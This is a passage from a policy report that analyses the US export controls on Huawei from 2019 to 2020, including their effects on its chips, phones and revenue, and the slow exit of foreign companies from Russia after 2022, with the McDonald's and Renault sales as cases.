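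Foundries now had to choose between using American tools and doing business with Huawei. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wondered whether some might remove the tools. No foundry could do so at the most advanced level in a reasonable time, and TSMC accepted no new Huawei orders after 15 May.

The rule came without advance notice but included a grace period. Chips already in production on 15 May could still reach Huawei if they left the foundry's country before midnight on 14 September 2020. The Bureau later refused a request to extend the deadline to November, saying that it had worked out the grace period with many producers and that no other producer had asked for more time.

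Huawei still had one legal route, which was to buy chips that a Taiwanese company had designed without its help and sold to many customers. ArentFox Schiff pointed this out to clients as good news. Caixin Global (2020) reported that analysts thought the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, an obvious alternative supplier, was at least a year behind HiSilicon. An analyst at the research firm Gartner expected Huawei to go further and let other design companies make customised chips for it, possibly with Huawei's intellectual property.

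### The rule of August 2020: any design

The Bureau closed this route three months later. From 17 August 2020 the rule covered chips from foundries that used American equipment, whoever designed the chips, if the seller knew that Huawei was a party to the sale or that the chip would go into a Huawei product. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* adds that the rule applied whatever Huawei's role in the sale, including as an intermediary.

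One industry association asked the Bureau to exempt chips made with production processes at least nine years old, arguing that they mattered less for security. The Bureau refused because it wanted to review every transaction. But it promised to judge licence applications case by case if the chips could support only 4G or older equipment, and it kept the presumption of refusal for 5G. The same rule ended the temporary general licence and kept only the permission to share information about security flaws.

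It also added 38 affiliates, many of them cloud-computing units, to the 69 entries made in May 2019 and the 46 made in August 2019, bringing the total to 153.

| In effect | Foreign-made goods covered | Grace for existing orders | Main gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Those with more than 25% controlled American content | Goods already in transit | Huawei's own designs from foreign foundries |
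| 15 May 2020 | Huawei designs made with American tools | Chips in production: until 14 September 2020 | Other companies' standard chips |
| 17 August 2020 | Any design made with American tools | Chips in production: until 14 September 2020 | Licensed sales, and sellers who did not know or did not comply |

The last rule thus gave suppliers 28 days to deliver chips already in production. Cutting Huawei off from advanced chips took sixteen months, from the first announcement in May 2019 to the deadline in September 2020. Exporters had almost no notice of any single rule, but Huawei could anticipate the later rules from the first one.

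### Stockpiling

Huawei began preparing before the listing. Chip purchases in the second half of 2018 were unusually large, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites reports that the company had stored three months' to a year's supply. One analyst put Huawei's normal demand at 8–9% of all semiconductors sold worldwide, so its stockpiling may have reduced China's 2018 trade surplus.

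Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*, which relays the Nikkei Asian Review, reports that Huawei began stockpiling at the end of 2018, just after Canada arrested the company's chief financial officer, and spent $23.45 billion on it in 2019. That figure probably includes ordinary stocks of materials and finished goods, so the extra chips would have cost less. By May 2020 Huawei had enough Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips for one and a half to two years, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020), also based on Nikkei's sources.

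A Bloomberg report of October 2020, republished by TechCentral, gives the best account of how Huawei used the grace periods. TSMC began to increase its output of Huawei's Tiangang chip, the most important component of a 5G base station, in late 2019 and had shipped more than two million by the deadline. Huawei told Chinese network operators that it could supply them through 2021 and beyond, and it won more than half of the 5G orders that state-owned carriers placed in 2020. These details come from unnamed people, and both companies declined to comment, but Huawei's later revenue from network equipment fits the account.

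The phone business had much less protection. In March 2021 an analyst at Counterpoint Research estimated that the chip stockpile would run out in that quarter or the next, according to Fortune (2021). That is at most nine months after the deadline. The difference arises largely because phones need far more chips. Huawei sold about 240 million phones in 2019, each with its own processor, while all of China's carriers together had built 690,000 5G base stations in roughly the first year. Buyers also expect a better phone processor every year, so a stored one loses value quickly.

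Even Huawei's base stations got worse in some respects. TechCentral reports that the company had to replace some secondary components with less sophisticated Chinese ones, which could raise power consumption. Huawei promised to compensate carriers for part of their extra electricity costs.

### Android

Google stopped much faster than the foundries. On 19 May 2019, three days after the listing took effect, Reuters reported that Google had suspended business with Huawei that involved transferring hardware, software or technical services. The temporary licence then let Google keep updating existing phones, so their owners noticed little. Starting with the Mate 30 in September 2019, Huawei's new phones came without Google's apps.

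Google could act this quickly because a phone maker needs its approval before it can install the apps on a new model. There were no factories to wind down and no warehouses for Huawei to fill. (A later section covers how fast providers have withdrawn AI and cloud services.)

Huawei lost the Play Store, Maps, Gmail and YouTube as built-in apps. It also lost Google Play Services, the background software that many other companies' apps use for notifications, location and payments. It kept the operating system because Google publishes the core of Android as open-source software, and American export rules generally don't cover published software. Huawei phones could still run many Android apps, though some worked badly or not at all without Google Play Services.

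This mattered little inside China, because Google's services had been largely unavailable there for years and users already relied on Chinese app stores. The research firm Canalys estimated that Huawei's sales in China grew 66% in the year to the third quarter of 2019, when it held 42% of the market. Canalys and other analysts attributed the growth partly to patriotic buying.

Abroad, by contrast, a phone without Google's apps was hard to sell. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2019 that its overseas phone sales had fallen by 40%. The company blamed the American measures for $12 billion of lost revenue in 2019 (Barrett, 2020, *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*). Huawei's estimate depends on a sales plan that outsiders cannot check. Huawei's revenue still rose by 19.1% in 2019.

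Huawei's substitute for Android is HarmonyOS, which it presented in August 2019 and brought to phones in June 2021. The first phone versions still contained Android code and ran Android apps. A version with no Android code and no support for Android apps reached the public in October 2024, more than five years after Google's suspension, and developers had to rewrite their apps for it. Counterpoint estimated that HarmonyOS ran on 17% of phones sold in China in early 2024, slightly more than Apple's system. Very few phones outside China have used it. Huawei could replace Android, but it could not offer Western users the Google apps they wanted.

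### Revenue, phones and Honor

Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, but it publishes annual reports with audited accounts. The 2020 revenue figure comes from China Daily (2021) and the 2021 figure from Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | +19.5% |
| 2019 | 859 | +19.1% |
| 2020 | 891 | +3.8% |
| 2021 | 637 | −28.6% |
| 2022 | 642 | +0.9% |
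| 2023 | 704 | +9.6% |
| 2024 | 862 | +22.4% |
| 2025 | about 880 | about +2% |

These figures show little effect from the 2019 listing. The loss of foreign-made chips had a visible effect, delayed because Huawei was using up its stock of chips. Revenue in the last quarter of 2020 was 11% lower than a year earlier, Fortune reports, and revenue for 2021 as a whole fell by more than 25%.

Huawei's revenue fell by 255 billion yuan from 2020 to 2021. It had regained more than half of that by 2024, which puts the recovery time at about four years from the September 2020 deadline. But revenue is a poor measure of what Huawei can still make, because some of the new revenue came from other products, such as systems for electric cars. The figures are also not adjusted for inflation or for the growth Huawei would otherwise have had.

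Phone shipments show the damage more directly. In the second quarter of 2020 Huawei sold more phones worldwide than any other company, with a share of about 20%. By the fourth quarter its share had fallen to about 8%, according to the research firm IDC, and in 2021 it dropped out of the top five. In China it held about 45% of the market in mid-2020. It returned to first place there in 2025, but with only about 16%.

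Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its brand of cheaper phones, in November 2020 to a group of Chinese dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Honor had sold about 70 million phones a year, and Huawei said the sale was meant to save the brand and its suppliers. The sale worked because the new company was not on the Entity List, so within months it could again buy chips from Qualcomm and apps from Google.

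The sale of Honor makes the effect of the cut-off hard to judge, as did the move of bank customers from VTB to Sberbank. Huawei lost a large business, but China's phone industry lost little, because the same engineers went on making the same kind of phone under a different owner. The sale also distorts Huawei's 2021 accounts, because it removed Honor's revenue and added a one-off gain that helped lift net profit to a record 113.7 billion yuan in the company's worst year for sales.

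*Battle Damage Assessment of U.S. Actions Toward Huawei (2019–2020)* (Fairman, O'Saben and colleagues, 2022) used commercial data to check the damage from outside. Fairman and colleagues wrote it for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Huawei's phone shipments to Mexico fell substantially while Apple's rose steadily. Its workforce did not shrink in line with revenue, which suggests that Huawei was paying to keep its engineers. Among its most exposed American suppliers, only NeoPhotonics, which had made almost half its sales to Huawei, clearly suffered. Fairman and colleagues concluded that the damage was severe, but their data end in 2021, the low point in the table.

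### Licensed sales

Much of what Huawei still bought from American companies was sold under licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 69% of applications to sell to Huawei, granting 113 licences worth about $61 billion, according to documents that a committee of the House of Representatives released in October 2021. The $61 billion equals about 45% of Huawei's 2020 revenue, but a licence only caps sales, usually over several years, so deliveries may have been far smaller.

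These licences allowed Huawei to keep making phones. Qualcomm received permission to sell it 4G processors, in line with the case-by-case policy of August 2020, so Huawei's leading phones of 2021 and 2022 had fast processors but no 5G. Officials had decided to deny Huawei 5G technology but let American companies keep selling it 4G. Critics in Congress nevertheless treated the licensed sales as evidence that the ban was failing.

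US officials narrowed the exemption over time. In early 2023 they largely stopped approving new licences, and in May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked some existing ones, including licences held by Intel and Qualcomm. By then Huawei had a Chinese source of 5G phone chips.

### Goods that reached Huawei without a licence

In April 2023 the Bureau fined the American disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million. It found that Seagate had shipped 7.4 million hard drives, worth more than $1.1 billion, to Huawei between August 2020 and September 2021. Seagate made the drives outside the United States, but with equipment covered by the foreign direct product rule. The company had argued that the rule did not apply to its drives. Its two competitors stopped selling to Huawei, so Seagate became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives.

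One company's reading of the rule was enough to keep this link open for a year. The penalty was about 27% of the sales and came nineteen months after the last shipment, too late to reduce those shipments, though it may well deter other companies.

A more serious leak involved TSMC. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

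The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these *dies*, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. It attributed the number to government officials. If the number is right, this one customer got enough for about a million of Huawei's later 910C processors, which use two dies each.

The case shows the weakness of a rule that depends on what the seller knows. A foundry has hundreds of customers, and it sees each one's design and company name but not the final buyer. The 2020 rules almost completely stopped TSMC's open sales to Huawei, but four years later a single customer that hid its link to Huawei may have got more chips through than all other leaks combined.

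Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China, not just Huawei, but some finished chips are smuggled in. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nvidia legally sold China about a million of its weaker H20 chips that year, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers worth about $2.5 billion, of which they said at least $510 million worth had gone on to China in a few weeks of 2025. These figures can't be added together, because the think tank counted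 chips over a year, the newspaper valued sales over three months and the prosecutors described one alleged scheme. But the two dollar figures suggest that the lower end of the think tank's range is too low for 2025.

### Chips made in China

On 29 August 2023, just under three years after the final deadline, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a processor that Huawei had designed itself. TechInsights found that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process (the number labels a generation of technology, and smaller is better). TSMC had been making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei since 2018 and had moved on to 5 nanometres in 2020.

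SMIC did this without the newest lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government has never allowed SMIC to buy them. Instead, SMIC repeated the printing steps on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

It is unclear whether the chip was substitution or leakage. Huawei's supplier, SMIC, was Chinese, but the August 2020 rule applies to foundries in China too, and SMIC's factories contained American machines. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken the law. SMIC had bought much of its equipment while this was still legal, so the machines were themselves a stockpile, which keeps producing chips for years as long as spare parts and servicing last.

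Huawei had also invested to bring this about. Fairman and colleagues found that 87% of its outside investment after the 2019 restrictions went to microelectronics companies, mainly mature private firms in China. They saw no comparable rise in Huawei's own microelectronics patents and inferred that it was buying into existing suppliers more than developing the technology itself. This inference is less certain than the investment figure because companies often keep manufacturing methods secret instead of patenting them.

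Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend series, are now the more important product. According to MEXC News, Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole series. Both years' figures include dies already in stock. Each 910C uses two dies, so 600,000 would need 1.2 million, and the TSMC dies from the Sophgo orders could be a large part of that. Nobody outside Huawei seems to know how many of those TSMC dies are left, and until they run out, Huawei's sales will overstate what SMIC can produce.

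Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reports that Huawei's AI-chip revenue is expected to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The American and Chinese governments have both contributed to demand. Customs disputes and American conditions blocked deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China despite export licences, and Chinese authorities urged companies to buy Chinese products.

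In September 2026 Huawei announced that its next processor for training AI models, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that this is two quarters early, while City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) gives the company's figure of three quarters. But Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

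Each Huawei chip is also weaker than its American rivals. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Ascend processors still in development offer less computing power than the best Nvidia chips already on sale, based on the two companies' published specifications. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) also describes Huawei as trailing Nvidia's top products.

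Huawei compensates by joining hundreds or thousands of chips into systems that work like one computer. It says it has delivered more than 1,000 such systems to over 370 customers. City News Service states that they match the capacity of systems with advanced Nvidia chips, but it gives no test results and was reporting from Huawei's own conference. The method needs many more chips for the same work, which is a problem because Huawei is short of them, and moving data between chips takes a lot of energy. One of the systems announced in September 2026 links 4,096 of the new processors, fewer than Huawei had outlined earlier. An analyst quoted by dpa-AFX thought this raised questions about Huawei's plans for larger systems.

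### Did the cut-off fail?

People who say the cutoff failed can point to the revenue table. Huawei survived and is again the largest phone seller in China. It now has its own operating system and leads a Chinese chip industry that had far fewer customers before 2019, when Huawei could buy from TSMC. They argue that the Americans gave up their influence over Huawei and created a competitor. The investment data support part of this argument, because Huawei's money moved into Chinese chip companies soon after the restrictions began. But the Chinese government had been trying to build such an industry for years, so some of this would have happened anyway.

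The argument that the cutoff worked is based on Huawei's chips. In 2020 Huawei was among the first companies in the world to sell a phone with a 5-nanometre processor. In December 2025 TechInsights examined the processor in Huawei's newest phone and found that it was made with an improved SMIC process that was still clearly less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. By then Apple had been selling phones with 3-nanometre chips for two years. After five years, Huawei had still not fully regained its earlier position, while its competitors had advanced by a full generation.

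The second reading is stronger as an account of technology, and the first as an account of the company.

The listing was meant to restrict Huawei's access to American technology, and for advanced chips it did so for years. If it was also meant to remove Huawei as a force in telecommunications, it failed, because the company kept its home market and had stockpiled enough base-station chips to serve it.

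The Huawei rules were also not the only cause of the gap in chips. Controls on lithography machines and, from October 2022, on chipmaking equipment for China as a whole held back SMIC, and without them Huawei would probably have caught up further. Cutting off one company worked for as long as no other supplier could replace those it had lost, and it took separate measures against the whole Chinese chip industry to prevent such a replacement.

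The order of the steps also gave Huawei time to stockpile. If the August 2020 rule had come in May 2019, Huawei would have faced it with the three months' to a year's supply it reportedly held in late 2018. It would not have had most of the two million base-station chips that TSMC made for it from late 2019.

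## Getting companies to leave a country: the exits from Russia

Most of the foreign companies that pulled back from Russia decided to do so within about seven weeks of the invasion, but carrying out the decision took far longer. By July 2026 about a third of the foreign groups with known revenue in Russia had sold or closed their business there, and three more were completing their exit each month. TSMC only had to stop shipping chips to Huawei, but a company with a factory in Russia had to find a buyer and get permission from the Russian government, which had good reason to make leaving expensive.

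### The stages of leaving

A company with factories or shops in Russia usually left in stages. It first announced that it would leave or that it was reviewing its options. It then suspended operations, closing shops or stopping production but keeping the subsidiary, the leases and often the staff. Later it sold or liquidated the subsidiary. Even after a sale, it might go on supplying the business with parts, ingredients or software.

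Many companies left Russia slowly or only in part. *The Russian Business Retreat* (Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases. The paper manufacturer International Paper said in March 2022 that it would "explore strategic options" for its half of a Russian joint venture, but did not arrange a sale until January 2023. IBM suspended its business soon after the invasion but paid its Russian staff until the summer. Coca-Cola largely stopped making and selling its own brand but kept producing local drinks through a renamed subsidiary. BP announced in February 2022 that it would give up its 19.75% stake in the oil company Rosneft, withdrew its directors and wrote off $24.4 billion. A year later it still owned the shares, and Rosneft was paying dividends on them into an account that BP did not draw on.

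A count of announced exits would have included BP and International Paper by the spring of 2022, but neither had completed a sale by the end of that year. Hardly any count covers the last stage, when the company stops trading with its former subsidiary.

### The dispute over the count

The Yale team graded companies from A to F. An A meant a clean break, a B the suspension of all or nearly all business, a C a large cut, a D a pause in new investment while business went on, and an F business as usual. The team based the grades on public commitments and ignored private assurances. Its well-known figure of more than 1,000 companies covers those that had publicly announced a suspension or a withdrawal, so it includes temporary closures as well as departures.

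*Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (Evenett and Pisani, 2023) counts only completed sales and closures as divestment. It uses Orbis, a commercial database of companies, to find Russian subsidiaries with at least $1 million of revenue in any of the previous five years and an ultimate owner registered in the EU or a G7 country. According to the University of St.Gallen (2023), where Evenett teaches, the search found 2,405 subsidiaries owned by 1,404 companies. By the end of November 2022, 8.5% of these companies had divested at least one subsidiary. Evenett and Pisani explain in *A reality check on divestment from Russia* (The Jordan Times, 2023) that they left out promises to leave because companies might break them, and suspensions because a suspended business still has taxes to pay and workers under contract.

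The Yale team and the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) replied jointly in February 2023, accusing the Swiss researchers of using misrepresented or even fabricated data. Nothing in the reply shows fabrication, but its complaint about the sample is sound. The 1,404 "Western" companies included the Russian supermarket chain X5, the aluminium producer Rusal and the internet company Yandex, because Orbis placed their ultimate owners in the West. The list also included hundreds of private individuals, many of them Russian businesspeople, but omitted Citigroup, Carlsberg and Boeing. Sonnenfeld and colleagues found only about 500 genuine Western multinationals in it.

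Each Russian company counted, such as a supermarket chain, lowers the exit rate because it cannot leave Russia. If all of the roughly 120 exits in the Swiss study were by the 500 multinationals, the rate would be 24%. Including the exits that the study missed according to the reply, such as Fujitsu's, would raise it further.

But the 500 are also a selection, because a company needed about $100 million in global revenue, with about 1% of it from Russia, to qualify. That leaves out many smaller firms, and KSE's own data suggested that smaller firms were more likely to stay. The Swiss measure is also generous in one respect, since a company with five subsidiaries counts once it has sold one.

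The two sides gave similar figures for completed exits. By 29 January 2023, almost a year after the invasion, KSE had counted 179, which was 5.9% of the entries in its database and about 13% of the foreign groups with known Russian revenue. Evenett and Pisani thought any figure between 5% and 13% was defensible for a date two months earlier.

They disagreed about whether a company has left once it has announced its departure and closed its doors. The answer depends on the purpose of the cut-off. If the aim is to deprive customers of a product quickly, a suspension is enough. But the company still owns its business in the country and can reopen in a day.

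The reply was also too optimistic in claiming that virtually all the companies that had declared an exit were really leaving. Five months later, the Yale Chief Executive Leadership Institute's *Companies Failing to Keep Promises to Leave Russia* (2023) named Heineken, Philip Morris, Reckitt Benckiser and Mondelez among those that had broken their promises. Heineken did sell its Russian business that August, for one euro, seventeen months after announcing that it would. Philip Morris and Mondelez were still in Russia in 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe.

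### Three percentages from one database

In July 2026 the KSE Institute listed 4,300 foreign companies and organisations. It classed 565 as having completed their exit, 1,373 as having curtailed their business, and 2,362 as staying. The share that has left depends on which total the exits are divided by.

| Basis | Exited | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries in the database | 565 | 4,300 | 13% |
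| Foreign groups with known revenue in Russia | 565 | 1,646 | 34% |
| Revenue of those groups in Russia in 2021 | $114.9 billion | $320.4 billion | 36% |

The 13% is the least useful figure because many of the 4,300 entries are companies that only exported to Russia, or sports bodies, media firms and associations that never had a business there to sell. KSE prefers the 1,646 groups. The share is higher, at 43%, when measured by staff, because the companies that left had employed many people.

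For the same reason, not all of the 1,373 companies that curtailed business have broken a promise. KSE records an exit only when the owner changes, the subsidiary is liquidated or the company officially confirms that the sale has closed, so an exporter that stopped shipping in March 2022 can remain in this group even though it has done all it can. The group also includes companies that announced a temporary cut four years ago and have decided nothing since.

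KSE works with Ukrainian ministries and campaigns for companies to leave, so it has an interest in the result. But its rule for completed exits is strict, and its count of them is probably too low. The main weakness of that count is that Russia has closed part of the company register, and KSE says it may have missed some exits. The count of companies staying may be too high, because it includes any company for which KSE has found no news of an exit.

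KSE reports that the share of companies leaving rose sharply until mid-April 2022 and has hardly changed since. In its database, 44% of entries had either curtailed business or completed an exit in January 2023, compared with 45% in July 2026, although the database had grown by more than a thousand entries. Over the same period, the share that had completed an exit rose from 6% to 13%.

Companies have almost stopped leaving. More than 190 completed an exit in 2023 and 80 in 2025, according to Realtid's *Fast i Ryssland*, a Swedish article based on a Bloomberg investigation. In the first half of 2026, KSE found eight sales and ten liquidations. Half of the 565 exits were complete by about the middle of 2023, nearly a year and a half after the invasion. The closing time is therefore about seven weeks if the link is the decision to do business in Russia, and more than four years if it is ownership.

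Foreign companies' revenue in Russia fell from about $320 billion in 2021 to $246 billion in 2022 and $198 billion in 2023, then levelled off at about $201 billion in 2024 and 2025. The fall of roughly $120 billion is close to the 2021 revenue of the companies that left, $115 billion. This suggests that much of the revenue passed to new owners, though inflation and the exchange rate also affect the totals.

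### Why companies left

No EU, American or G7 sanction required a company to sell its Russian subsidiary. Some sanctions made a business hard to run, for example by banning the parts it needed. But sellers of food, clothes and coffee could mostly have stayed, so their departure was over-compliance. So was much of the Western banks' retreat, which badly damaged Russian imports. United Airlines, which had no assets in Russia, voluntarily stopped flying through Russian airspace. It then had to cancel its routes from New York to Mumbai and San Francisco to New Delhi, which Air India could still fly more quickly and cheaply.

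Public pressure was clearly one motive for leaving. Boris Titov, an envoy of President Putin, said in January 2026 that companies that stayed would have lost customers in their home countries (RBC, *Титов допустил возврат иностранных компаний*).

Kanchanasakdichai, Liaukonytė and Žaldokas (2026), in *Geopolitical Pressure, Consumer Demand, and Corporate Responses*, tested how far this was true using card payments, Twitter posts and share prices for 220 companies with shops, restaurants or hotels in the United States. After the Yale team published its first list on 8 March 2022, far more posts linked the companies listed as remaining in Russia to the war, and those companies' weekly American sales fell by about 12%.

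The evidence for the sales figure is weak. Only ten companies in the sample were listed as remaining in Russia, the effect disappears when companies are weighted equally rather than by sales, and separate supermarket data show no boycott. Attention on Twitter predicted withdrawals better than sales did. Companies that drew unusual attention when the list appeared were more likely to withdraw later, whether or not their sales had fallen. Fear of a boycott may therefore have influenced companies more than any actual boycott.

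Among companies that had only made an announcement, those whose share price held up better afterwards were less likely to go further. The paper suggests that companies used the announcement to find out whether it would be enough. All 43 complete exits in the sample were by companies with substantial business in Russia. This is partly a matter of definition, because a company without staff or revenue there has little to sell.

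The evidence on investors is mixed. Sonnenfeld and colleagues cite earlier Yale work in which each step up in grade was associated with a 1–2% higher share return in the month after the invasion. Kanchanasakdichai and colleagues find that investors marked down companies exposed to Russia when it invaded and hardly reacted to the list. The grades may therefore partly reflect how exposed each company was initially, although the Yale team found no such link.

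KSE calls geography the most important factor in whether a company left. Companies from countries that imposed sanctions were much more likely to leave than others, though there were large differences among those countries. By November 2022, 15.8% of American companies in the Swiss sample had divested a subsidiary, but only 5.3% of German ones. Governments had created some of the obstacles to leaving. In 2022 the EU banned supplying Russian companies with accounting, consulting and legal services that a seller may need to complete a sale, while the United States exempted services for winding down or selling a business. Germany had also insured €7.4 billion of its companies' investments in Russia against political risks, so some owners could afford to wait.

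### What held companies back

The simplest reason to stay was money. Foreign companies in KSE's database earned $19.5 billion after tax in Russia in 2024. Food and medicine were largely free of sanctions, and a company that left could expect a competitor to take its shelf space. Novaya Gazeta Europe found 27 large American investors that had promised to leave or cut back but had not left, and 23 of them sold food, drink, tobacco or medicine. Contracts kept other companies tied to Russia. TGI Fridays said that independent franchisees owned its Russian restaurants and had decided to stay open, and Shell kept taking Russian gas under existing agreements.

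The Russian government added its own barriers and raised them over time. During 2022 it began requiring official approval for every sale by a company from an "unfriendly" country, and a discount of at least 50% on an independent valuation. In October 2022 Putin made sales of 45 foreign-owned banks subject to his personal approval. Citigroup's sale needed his signature, and as the bank prepared to leave, it forgave the outstanding loans of about 1,000 clients.

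Since late 2024 the minimum discount has been 60% of the valuation, and the exit payment to the Russian state has been 35% of it. If an approved Russian valuer puts a factory at €100 million, the owner can ask for at most €40 million, and the exit payment is €35 million. If the seller bears that payment, €5 million is left, and it may end up in a restricted account in Russia that foreign owners cannot in practice use. The American laser maker IPG Photonics sold its Russian subsidiary in 2024 for $51.1 million, less than the $74 million in cash that the subsidiary held.

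Buyers are scarce too. A buyer must be acceptable to the Kremlin but not under sanctions in the seller's home country. An adviser who handled the year-long exit of Frigoglass, a Greek maker of refrigerators, told Bloomberg that only about half a dozen realistic buyers remained.

Staying has also become risky. In January 2026 the Russian state took over four factories of the Danish insulation maker Rockwool, which wrote off €469 million. Rockwool had kept ownership of its Russian subsidiary but cut it off from the rest of the group. According to the Russian news site iStories, the subsidiary has since given 600 million roubles to the war effort under its new managers. The state took control of three Akzo Nobel companies in July, of Nestlé's and Auchan's Russian businesses on 17 September and of Metro's soon afterwards. A German lawyer quoted by Realtid says owners fear losing assets that the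 state has in practice already taken.

The delay between announcing an exit and completing the sale gave Russia time to respond. Companies that sold in the spring of 2022 faced few of these rules. Those that waited for a better price faced stricter terms, including a minimum discount that rose from 50% to 60%, and some lost their businesses.

### McDonald's and Renault

McDonald's and Renault both left Russia quickly, selling their businesses there for almost nothing and keeping a right to return. Their former businesses differed greatly in what they could do afterwards.

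| Stage | McDonald's | Renault |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Mid-March 2022 | Moscow plant, 23 March 2022 |
| Exit announced | 16 May 2022 | 16 May 2022 |
| Buyer | Alexander Govor, a licensee with 25 restaurants | Russian state bodies |
| Price | Undisclosed, reportedly symbolic | 1 rouble for its stake in the carmaker AvtoVAZ |
| Right to buy back | 15 years | 6 years |
| Restart | 12 June 2022 | June 2022 (AvtoVAZ) |

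McDonald's closed its restaurants while it considered what to do, then moved fast once it had decided to leave. The News International's *Russia's McDonald's renamed ahead of grand re-opening* reports that Govor took over the 850 restaurants three days after the company announced its exit. Simpson's *McDonald's Will Have A 15-Year Option To Buy Its Restaurants In Russia* reports that Russia's competition authority approved the deal on 2 June and disclosed McDonald's right to buy the restaurants back. Ten days later the first restaurants reopened as "Vkusno i tochka" ("Tasty and that's it").

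The terms of the sale helped keep the business intact. Govor agreed to employ the workers for at least two years on equivalent terms and to take over debts to suppliers and landlords, Restaurant Business reports. He told reporters at the reopening that he had kept all 51,000 employees, according to DW's *Russian fast-food chain to replace McDonald's*. McDonald's had given a figure of 62,000, so the two probably counted different groups or some people had already left. In July the new chain had trouble getting enough French fries, Fortune (2022) reports. The chain has since grown to more than 930 restaurants in 65 regions, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Measured by number of restaurants, remaining function is above 100%.

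Renault's factories needed much more from abroad. When AvtoVAZ restarted its main model in June 2022, the Lada Granta came without airbags or anti-lock brakes, because the plant could no longer get the foreign components. Renault's own plant in Moscow went to the city government, which revived the Soviet brand Moskvich and began assembling cars of Chinese design there that November. The buildings and workers had stayed in both cases, but a restaurant can buy potatoes and beef from local farms, and a modern car plant depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Ending ownership hurt the target only where supplies ended with it. (The next section follows branded goods and parts that still arrive through other countries.)

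### Buy-back rights and returns

Activists treated buy-back rights as proof that companies had not really left Russia. Sonnenfeld and colleagues disagreed, arguing that McDonald's had no operations left there, could have bought its restaurants back without a written option, and had little reason to do so during the war.

Later events suggest that these buyback rights were worth less than either side supposed. About one exit deal in five includes one, according to two Russian lawyers' article in Kommersant, *Бизнес с правом на возвращение* (2026). By April 2025, 30% of the rights held by American companies had expired, the head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Russia said in The Moscow Times' *Buyback Options Expired for 30% of U.S. Companies That Left Russia* (2025). The usual term fell from up to five years in 2022 to three in 2023, and companies leaving in 2025 typically got no buyback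 right. AvtoVAZ's chief executive said that Renault would have to put in nearly $1.3 billion to use its right.

A law of 4 August 2026 lets the new Russian owner of a business ask a court to cancel the foreign company's right to buy it back. The owner must show that the foreign company committed one of a list of hostile acts after 22 February 2022, such as supporting sanctions, publicly announcing its exit or suddenly stopping deliveries. The owner must also show either that the buy-back price differs from the market price by at least 25%, or that it kept the business going through further investment or other action. The former owner can claim compensation, which the court may reduce. McDonald's and Renault both announced their exits publicly, and both businesses needed work to restart, so both buy-back rights look vulnerable. According to the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, Govor said that McDonald's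 does not communicate with his company and shows no intention of coming back.

As of the end of October 2026, there is no documented case of a large company completing its exit and then buying back its Russian business. Russian officials contradict each other about whether any want to. Deputy finance minister Alexei Moiseev said in February 2026 that there were no real applicants among Western companies, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). In June Kirill Dmitriev, who runs the state's investment fund, spoke of signals from many European companies in Sputnik's *Many European Companies Want to Return to Russian Market* (2026). Moiseev's statement is more credible because it did not help the government, while Dmitriev named no companies and his job is to attract investors.

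Many companies have cheaply kept open the option of returning by renewing their Russian trademarks, but a trademark can be challenged after three years without use, and more than 300 companies were at risk of losing theirs by late 2025. ExxonMobil has a formal route back to its oil project on Sakhalin island if it publicly supports lifting Western sanctions. On 28 October 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak said that Russia was not in talks with American companies about returning to its oil and gas projects, according to Sputnik's *Russia Not Currently Discussing Return of US Companies to Oil, Gas Projects* (2026).

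## Tracing goods that arrive by other routes

Traders began sending banned goods to Russia through other countries within about two months of the first wartime export bans, and the new routes kept growing for about another year. Estimates of how much of the lost trade these routes replaced range from under 10% to about half, mainly because the studies count different goods.

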